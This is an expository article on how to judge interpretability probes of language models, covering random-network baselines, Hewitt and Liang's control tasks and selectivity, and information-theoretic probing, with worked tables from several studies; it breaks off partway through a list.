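In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many of them find plausible patterns in networks with random weights.

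In one demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews were run through a BERT with random weights, and the token vectors in each sentence were averaged. A simple probe on these averages predicted whether the review was positive or negative better than chance. This was possible because words like "awful" reveal the sentiment, and the average of random word vectors still contains some information about which words occurred.

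Their remedy turns the untrained-network baseline into a statistical test. Let T be the probe's score on the trained network. The researchers randomise the network B times, train a new probe each time, and record the scores T₁ to T_B. Then

p = (1 + number of scores T_b that are at least T) / (B + 1)

The p-value estimates how often a random network would do as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, p can still fall below 0.05.

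Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 100 random networks. No layer of the trained network beat them on sentiment, and only the middle layers did on part of speech. An ordinary comparison with chance would have counted many more layers as successes. The sentiment result shows only that this probe and dataset could not distinguish what BERT had learned from what can be predicted from the words themselves. BERT may still contain information about sentiment.

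If researchers apply the test to every layer separately, they still face the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. With 13 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 49%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

### Probing for place and time

The same paper re-examines a well-known claim about larger models, from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of artworks, news headlines and historical figures' deaths.

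These probes predict numbers instead of classes. The researchers scored them with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. On Llama-2-70B, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. Dates scored between 0.75 and 0.89. MLP probes did little better for places around the world and worse for New York.

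Gurnee and Tegmark realised that the probe might be learning geography itself rather than reading it from the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates and predict that every place is in the middle of its country. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in exactly the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference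 (0.115 and 0.119).

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment for world places on Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. They compared the trained model with 20 copies that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in every layer above. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than chance. The trained layers improved the prediction slightly, while the random layers made it worse, with an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer.

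At the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The standard deviation here measures only how much the random networks differ from one another, which is very little. The trained layers in Pythia-160m therefore clearly add something, but not much. Llama-2-70B has more than 400 times as many weights, so its trained layers may well add more.

A name's spelling can also reveal where a place is, as "San Miguel" suggests somewhere Spanish-speaking. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the original R² for places in the world and the United States. The raw score therefore greatly overstates the model's knowledge, though a substantial part of it remains after accounting for spelling.

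### Which weights to randomise

Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the word vectors, which tests whether training gave the network any information about the property. Wieting and Kiela kept the trained word vectors, so their baseline tests whether the layers above them add anything to the network's information about individual words.

Randomizing the embeddings as well as the layers would matter a lot for geography. A random vector for "Lyon" is unrelated to one for "Paris", so a fully random network could help with a new name only if it shared tokens with names in the training data. Pythia would beat that baseline easily, but most of its lead would come from the embeddings. Random layers can also make good embeddings harder for a probe to decode, as they did in Pythia. A trained layer might then beat the random layers and still add nothing to the embeddings, so researchers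 should also report the score at layer 0.

Méloux and colleagues list other baselines, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained copy of the network, and rotating the vectors at random. Random rotation is no use for a linear probe, because the probe can undo it by rotating its weights, which changes neither their size nor the probe's predictions and score. Shuffling the labels tests the probe's fitting procedure without changing the network.

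### A different trained network

A random network is too weak a baseline when the property concerns the model's own behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise to Llama-3.3-70B. The model asked for clarification on 42 of them and gave a substantive response to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali then tested whether a linear probe could predict from the last token of the prompt which the model would do.

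The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so always giving the same answer scores 0.5. The score was 0.63 at the first layer and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Shuffling the labels 200 times never produced a score as high as those of the middle and later layers.

The probe behind this result may only be detecting that some requests are vague, which any competent model would represent, and not the model's decision. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had not produced any of these responses, to predict what the large model did. That probe scored 0.72, so much of the large-model probe's lead over chance comes from information about the prompt that a different model also has.

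The remaining 14-point gap could reflect something specific to the large model's decision. It could also arise because a larger model extracts more detail from the prompt, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. A model of similar size from another company would be a stricter comparison. With only 100 examples, each score has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

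### The upper bound

Baselines do not show how high a score could go. Belinkov lists three ways to estimate this: human performance on the task, the best published result, or the performance of a model trained directly on the task. Even the highest of these is rarely 100%, because some labels are wrong and some texts are ambiguous.

Garg combines a baseline, called the floor, with an upper bound, called the ceiling, to calculate how much of the available room a probe uses:

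U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the invented example, the probe's accuracy is 97% and the ceiling is 98%. The probe covers 99% of the gap between chance and the ceiling. It covers 88% of the gap if the baseline is word lookup, 75% if it is the untrained network and 50% if it is the other trained network.

The ceiling matters most when the data changes. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then probed the largest for a quantity that determines how much weight each study should get. On a new kind of data, which contained less information about the quantity, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe went from covering 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling to covering 82%, so its lower R² doesn't show that the network's representation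 got worse.

In that experiment, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For language, the ceiling has to come from another trained model. If that model is poor, the ceiling is too low and the probe looks better than it is.

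## Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained-network baseline runs the same probing task on a network that has not been trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead keep the original network and train the probe on a task that the network cannot have learned.

Probes do well on untrained networks because a probe can learn much of a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang worry that the same may happen with a trained network, because if its vectors preserve everything about a sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. A control task measures how well the probe can learn labels word by word.

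### Random tags for words

The control task for part of speech takes four steps:

1. List every word type in the dataset.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word type. Hewitt and Liang used 45 tags and drew them in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for it, in both the training and the test data.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors, and score it on the held-out data.

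Here is an invented example:

| Word | the | dog | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | noun | adverb | adjective | noun | verb |

In "the saw is blunt", the real tag of "saw" changes to noun, but its control tag is still adjective. Context therefore doesn't help with the control task, and neither does grammar, because the control tag of "dog" gives no information about the control tag of "cat". The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the word's control tag.

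Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Even a perfect memoriser cannot get 100% on the control task, because some test words never occur in the training data. If s is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)c

With s = 95% and c = 15%, for instance, the ceiling is 95.8%. The ceiling depends on how the researchers split the data. If no word type appears in both the training and test sets, s is zero, no probe can beat guessing on the control task, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance.

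### Random links for dependencies

Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word that each word depends on, its parent in the parse tree. The answer is a position in the sentence, and a randomly drawn position might not exist in a shorter sentence. They therefore drew one of three behaviours for each word type, with equal probability:

- attach to itself
- attach to the first word of the sentence
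- attach to the last word of the sentence

If "dog" is randomly assigned the rule "attach to the last word", its control parent is "cat" in "the dog saw the cat" and "barked" in "the dog barked". The resulting links rarely form a tree, but this doesn't affect the scoring, because the real task also scores each word separately.

### How much the probes could memorise

The researchers trained their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text. The MLP probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependencies, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scored word j as the parent of word i by computing h_jᵀAh_i, which is linear in each of the two vectors, and picked the word with the highest score.

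The table gives real accuracy − control accuracy = selectivity, in percentage points. A few differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. Dropout, used in the middle column of results, randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With 40% dropout | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
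| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 − 93.2 = 4.2 | 97.4 − 94.1 = 3.4 | 97.2 − 81.7 = 15.4 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 | 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7 | 91.0 − 83.1 = 7.9 |
| Dependencies, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 | 93.8 − 93.1 = 0.7 | 90.5 − 84.3 = 6.2 |
| Dependencies, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 − 92.0 = 1.9 | 94.7 − 93.5 = 1.3 | 92.8 − 89.8 = 3.0 |

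On part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with a one-layer MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. On dependencies, the one-layer MLP scores slightly higher on arbitrary attachments than on real English ones. The linear probe also memorises a great deal, since it reaches 71.2% accuracy on random tags.

The selectivity scores of 26.0 for part of speech and 6.6 for dependencies are not comparable because their control tasks differ. The part-of-speech control task has 45 possible tags, but the dependency control task has only three behaviours, so it requires less memorising and a random guess is right a third of the time.

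The control score shows how easily a probe can memorise, but not how much of its accuracy on the real task comes from memorising, so selectivity is not accuracy with the memorised part removed. A probe that only memorised would match word lookup, at about 90% on the real task, whatever its control score. Reaching 97% therefore requires some use of context, by the network or by the probe.

### Restricting the probe

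Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make probes more selective without losing much accuracy. For part of speech, cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best, lowering accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Ten units are apparently enough to tell the tags apart but not to memorize arbitrary labels for thousands of words. For dependencies, a hidden layer of 50 units helped, and so did weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

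Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part of speech, but it greatly reduced the dependency probes' accuracy on the real task. The researchers reasoned that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. That is probably right, but part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task.

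Dropout was the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes at the time, but it did not consistently make the MLPs more selective. On part of speech, it made both slightly less selective. It helped the linear probe and raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, compared with 7.9 under the chosen settings. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech but helped the MLPs on dependencies.

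The linear and bilinear probes were still the most selective, even without tuning. But the most accurate dependency probes were MLPs, which suggests that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Getting that information means using a less selective probe.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the part-of-speech errors of ten linear probes with those of ten one-layer MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns, as in "rental equipment". The linear probes were better at names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the MLPs tended to label "Systems" a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The researchers suspect that the MLPs detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combined them. If so, the combination was made by the probe and is not evidence about ELMo.

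### Why ELMo's layers change places

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher for the second layer. The control scores below are accuracy minus selectivity.

| Vectors | Linear, accuracy | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
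|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The untrained network, which Hewitt and Manning used as a baseline, has ELMo's word embeddings but random weights above them. Layer 2's accuracy is barely distinguishable from this baseline's, and with the MLP probe it is slightly lower. Someone looking only at those scores could conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

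Hewitt and Liang propose that the probes use word identity to make their predictions. Layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings, so the word is easier to identify from its vectors. The word is harder to identify from layer 2, yet the linear probe's accuracy is only 0.6 points lower there. More of that accuracy must therefore come from something else, presumably from what the network has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

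This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Selectivity is 5.4 points higher for layer 2 because probe accuracy is 0.6 points lower than for layer 1 on the real task and 6.0 points lower on the control task. The whole advantage therefore comes from lower accuracy on random tags. The result undermines the claim that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, but it does not establish that layer 2 does. Scoring both layers on words that the probe never saw in training would be a more direct test.

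The reversal is also less general than the researchers suggest. They describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their results the bilinear dependency probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, and it is 5.2 points less accurate on layer 2.

### When a network simply remembers the word

One network's vector for each word might contain only the word's correct part of speech, while a second network's vectors also contain a code that identifies the word. A probe could read the part of speech perfectly from both. On the control task, the probe would do badly with the first network, because all nouns have the same vector, and very well with the second. The second network would therefore have much lower selectivity, even though it represents parts of speech equally well.

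Low selectivity therefore has at least two possible causes. The network may represent the property poorly, or it may preserve the word's identity along with the property. Word identity is useful for the tasks most language models are trained on.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the text, rather than a classifier on GPT-2's vectors, and left GPT-2's weights unchanged. The prefix gets GPT-2 to predict a label as the next token, such as the part of speech of "brand" in a given sentence. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP probe, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

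| Probe | Real task, trained | Control task, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real task, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the random network, the prompting probe did little better than always giving the most common tag (12.58%), so it seemed to learn almost nothing by itself. But with the trained network, it scored 74.48% on the control task, higher than the other two probes, which made it the least selective of the three.

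The contradiction led Li and colleagues to question the premise that a probe's control score depends only on the probe. If that were true, the score should be about the same whatever vectors the probe gets. All three control scores fell when the researchers randomised the network, so the score also depends on the representation.

This is a fair objection to the claim that control tasks isolate the probe. It is less damaging to selectivity as a rough guide, because Hewitt and Liang already treat accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill, rather than to thermometers. In their results, the same linear probe scores between 65.2% and 75.7% on random tags, depending on the vectors.

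Testing probes on a random network also doesn't show which probe learns least. A prefix changes the activations in every layer, so it relies partly on the network's own layers to perform the task, and Li and colleagues suggest that random weights may prevent this. A prefix that learns nothing with a random network may therefore still memorise a good deal with a trained one.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, arguing that the two are the same in terms of information. They use control functions, which alter the vectors instead of the labels.

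### Inflection and lexemes in newer models

The same difficulty affects a recent paper, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which used selectivity to study 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. The researchers trained linear and MLP probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

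In English, linear probes read inflection well at every depth, while their accuracy on lexemes tended to fall. The results for BERT-base look much like ELMo's:

| Depth in BERT-base | Inflection, accuracy | Inflection, control | Inflection, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 93.4% | 58.6% | 34.8 |
| Middle | 97.7% | 42.1% | 55.6 |
| Top | 95.1% | 34.2% | 60.9 |

From the middle layers to the top, the probe's accuracy falls on inflection but falls faster on random labels, so its selectivity rises. The faster drop is probably because the upper layers identify the word less clearly. Lexeme accuracy falls from 66.5% to 50.7% over the same layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

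Selectivity also varies with the size of the vectors. These are the results for inflection at the bottom of several models:

| Model | Numbers per vector | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 93.4% | 58.6% | 34.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 92.9% | 64.0% | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 93.6% | 80.5% | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 91.5% | 85.6% | 5.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 89.7% | 76.9% | 12.8 |
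| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 1.7 |

Accuracy on the real task hardly varies, but accuracy on the control task tends to rise with the length of the vector, because a longer vector gives a linear probe more weights to memorise with. The researchers write that higher selectivity means the probe is extracting true linguistic information. Taken literally, this would mean that the bottom of Pythia has almost no information about inflection, even though the probe gets 94.2% right and the "-ed" of "walked" is in the word itself. A fair comparison between models would have to give every probe the same number of inputs.

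Selectivity was much lower for lexemes than for inflection, and the researchers concluded that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers. But the lexeme task is itself nearly a control task, because a probe has to learn that "walked" goes with one label and "jumped" with another. It is easier than a task with random labels mainly because related forms, such as "walk" and "walked", share a label and probably have similar vectors.

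If that is the reason, selectivity should disappear in a language like Chinese, where words hardly change their form and almost every word is its own lexeme. In the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe's selectivity for lexemes was −0.1 points in Chinese, 12.1 in English, and 21.8 in Russian, which has many more word endings than English. German, at 10.4, does not quite fit the pattern. The low figures may therefore reflect the task more than the models. The researchers also note that lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection prediction, which could explain part of the gap.

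A third study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), found negative selectivity. It used linear probes for twelve properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. For two of these properties, a word's distance from its parent and its depth in the parse tree, selectivity rose steadily but was below zero at every measurement. The researchers explain that these properties depend mostly on the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word, which is easier for a probe to read. A negative value here does not mean that the model lacks the property.

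They also found that control scores barely changed as the models trained, so for many properties the selectivity curve was the accuracy curve moved down. Selectivity may add little when researchers compare one model at different stages of training, but it also does little harm.

### Properties of phrases and sentences

A control task needs a unit that recurs with the same label. For part of speech, that unit is the word. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences, because the same sentence seldom occurs twice.

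Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, met this problem when they probed seven models in six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa. They built a control task for part of speech in the usual way. They could not build one for news topics, and they decided against one for named entities because a name can span several words and it is not obvious how to assign random labels to spans. For both of these tasks, they used networks with random weights instead.

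For part of speech, they found that selectivity was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and later ones, and fell slightly at the end. They conclude that syntax is concentrated in the middle-to-last layers. That may be true, but selectivity would follow a similar curve if every layer represented part of speech equally well and information about word identity gradually faded from layer to layer.

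Sometimes researchers can base the control label on a substitute for the word. Wang and colleagues probed for whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and made the control label depend on the last token before the verb. That token is a sensible choice because guessing the real label from it alone gives 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label.

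Other studies have no use for a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trained probes to read how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words that were not in the training data. The researchers argue that a control task would be pointless, since memorising the training words would not help with new ones. This is correct, and the split is arguably a better safeguard than a control task, because it prevents that kind of memorising instead of estimating it. However, a probe could still learn to count letters itself if the vectors contain the spelling. Only the simplicity of the probes, which the researchers also cite, offers some protection against that.

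Subtracting a control score from such a split can even mislead. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their probes of word statistics on separate word sequences and scored them with R². The control probes did worse on the test sequences than always guessing the average, so their R² was negative. Subtracting it made selectivity higher than the probe's score on the real task.

### Random by word, by example or by position

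Many papers now use "control task" for any test with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines it as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning that every occurrence of a word must get the same label. Leaving this out matters because the probe's score depends on which inputs share a label.

| How researchers randomise | What a probe needs to beat guessing on held-out data | What the score tests |
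|---|---|---|
| One random label per word type | Recognise the word and remember its label | How easily the probe can memorise words |
| A random label per example | Nothing would help | Whether the procedure leaks or inflates scores |
| One random label per position | Recognise the position and remember its label | How easily the probe can read positions |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | Learn how common each label is at each position | How much of the real score position could explain |

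If every example gets its own random label, a probe can't learn a pattern that carries over to new examples. Even a probe that memorises its training data perfectly would score at chance on held-out data, so a low score doesn't indicate the probe's capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to sort inputs into three classes, then shuffled the labels. Average accuracy across 13 models fell to 33.2%, very close to the one-third expected by chance. This is a useful check that no test labels had leaked into the training data, but a linear probe and a huge MLP would have given the same result.

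*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each of 191 questions about images a fixed random answer from A to D, and called this a control task in the sense of Hewitt and Liang. But each question has its own label, so the labels are randomized by example. Subtracting control accuracy from real accuracy is also a problem here, because the random answers were equally likely, while 71 of the 191 real answers were A. Always answering A would score 37% on the real task, but no strategy should be expected to beat 25% on the random one. A probe that had learned only which answer is most common would therefore appear to have a selectivity of about 12 points. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing tags in proportion to their real frequencies.

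When labels change in a regular way through a text, a probe could predict them from position alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small models on tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether a running count is odd or even. As a control, the researchers gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern that depends on position alone. On the odd-or-even task, the best guess from position alone is right 50% of the time. The control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%, so position explains none of the real probes' success.

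### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied two position controls to the same probes, so the two are easy to compare. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once directly. They then copied one vector at a time from the written reasoning into the direct run, replacing the last vector of the prompt, and recorded whether the model now answered correctly. They used linear probes to predict this outcome from the copied vector.

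The probes had an average AUC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. But vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far into the reasoning a vector comes from.

For the first control, the researchers gave each position one random label, the same for every question. For the second, they shuffled the real outcomes among vectors at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate but the label no longer depended on the question.

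| Labels | Llama, AUC | Qwen, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Outcomes shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores with one random label per position show that the probes can read position to some extent. The shuffled outcomes matter more because they show how much position helps with the real labels, which is very little. The first control exaggerates the problem because neighbouring positions can get opposite labels, which makes position more useful than it is in the real task, where success rates differ less sharply.

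The real probe beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks for both models. The lead was negligible in one case, Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe's AUC was 0.524. This was 0.042 above the shuffled control and below the control with random labels per position.

Neither control rules out that the probes recognise easy questions. Shuffling within a position mixes outcomes from different questions. If more vectors succeed on easy questions, a probe that detects easiness would beat both controls even if it couldn't distinguish useful vectors from useless ones in the same piece of reasoning. Testing for this would require shuffling outcomes within each question, or scoring the probe only on pairs of vectors from the same question.

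## Amount of information versus ease of reading it

Researchers use control tasks to penalize probes that can learn a lot by themselves. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mistake and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Their argument depends on a precise definition of how much information a representation contains about a label.

### Entropy and mutual information

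Entropy measures how uncertain a label is, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here T is the label and p(t) is the share of cases in which it has the value t. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and 16 equally common part-of-speech tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 tags in the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used have a lower entropy, 3.61 bits, because some tags are more common than others.

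The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the representation R. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) for BERT directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every vector. A probe provides an estimate. Its expected cross-entropy on new data is

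H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p stands for the true probabilities and q for the probe's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the cost of the probe's errors. It is never negative, so a probe's cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), and H(T) − H_q(T | R) is never above the true mutual information. If several probes give different estimates, the highest one is the closest to the truth. This is the case for choosing the best-performing probe.

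Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, because a probe can only learn to predict a label from a representation that contains information about it. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning words is part of knowing a language.

### Why no layer can add information

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about any function f of a sentence S:

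I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. This is true even though BERT learned from billions of words, because mutual information is defined using the true probability of every label given every sentence, and a reader who knew those probabilities would have nothing to learn from BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two words in context ever get the same vector, each vector in principle identifies the whole sentence it came from, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. In this sense, BERT doesn't add linguistic information, and layer 8 doesn't have more syntactic information than layer 3.

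The assumption that every vector is unique now has strong support for text-generating models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, a standard model of this kind gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no two identical vectors. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In the models it covers, a word's vector depends only on that word and the text before it, so the vector for "love" in "love is blind" cannot be used to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

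Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from vectors. Their algorithm starts at the beginning of the text and tries tokens at each position until the model produces the observed vector. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2's vectors, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the tokens in random order took over an hour.

They conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. That is right for any property that the text so far determines. But the algorithm needs the vectors at every position and runs the model for each guess. No ordinary probe does this, so information can be fully present in a form that few methods can extract.

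### An example with two bits

Suppose a layer stores two independent random bits, A and B, as two coordinates of its vector. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the vector determines it, so the mutual information between the vector and the label is 1 bit.

A linear probe trained on this layer scores 50%, because its cross-entropy is lowest when all its weights are zero and it gives each label a probability of 0.5 in every case. A line can get three of the four cases right, as in the earlier example with "not", but its cross-entropy would be higher. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to compute the label. One computes A + B, the other computes the larger of 0 and A + B − 1, and the label is the first minus twice the second.

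Now suppose the next layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it in a third coordinate.

| Layer | Contents | Mutual information | Linear probe | Small MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| Second | A, B, A xor B | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

The second layer has the same mutual information with the label as the first, but a linear probe can read the label only from the second. Whether the second layer added anything depends on whether we measure the amount of information or how easily a linear probe can read it. Researchers disagree about which of these probing should measure.

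### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline. They use a control function c, which removes something from the representation while the labels stay the same. Theirs replaces BERT's vector for a word in context with a static vector for the word. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

To estimate it, they train one probe on each kind of vector and subtract the cross-entropies:

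estimated gain = H_q₂(T | c(R)) − H_q₁(T | R)

The estimated gain can be negative, although the true gain cannot, if the probe on BERT's vectors falls further short of the ideal than the other probe does.

They applied this to the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For every estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The static vectors came from fastText, which provides a separate set for each language. These are some of the results, in bits:

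| Task and language | Entropy of labels | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
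| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but Pimentel and colleagues stress that the gain was never more than about 12% of the labels' entropy. That percentage understates BERT's advantage. In English, BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty about dependency labels that fastText left.

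The negative gains cannot be real, so they must come from differences in how well each probe learned to read its vectors. Even with powerful probes, the experiment therefore measured a mixture of the amount of information and the ease of reading it.

Perfect probes would not solve the problem. If every vector identifies its sentence, the true gain is the information that the sentence adds about a word's label beyond what the word itself provides. This amount depends on the language, such as English or Finnish, and would be the same for any network with unique vectors, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that the field should define ease of extraction rigorously, though they do not attempt it in that paper.

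### Do the gain and selectivity agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rewrite the cross-entropy as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low value can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well. This is compatible with what Pimentel and colleagues say. A good fit cannot create information, but the same probe can fit one representation better than another that contains just as much information.

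Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the gain and selectivity are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Both subtract the probe's loss on the real task from its loss on a control, so they can differ only through the control. The equivalence has three conditions:

- Selectivity has to use cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang used accuracy.
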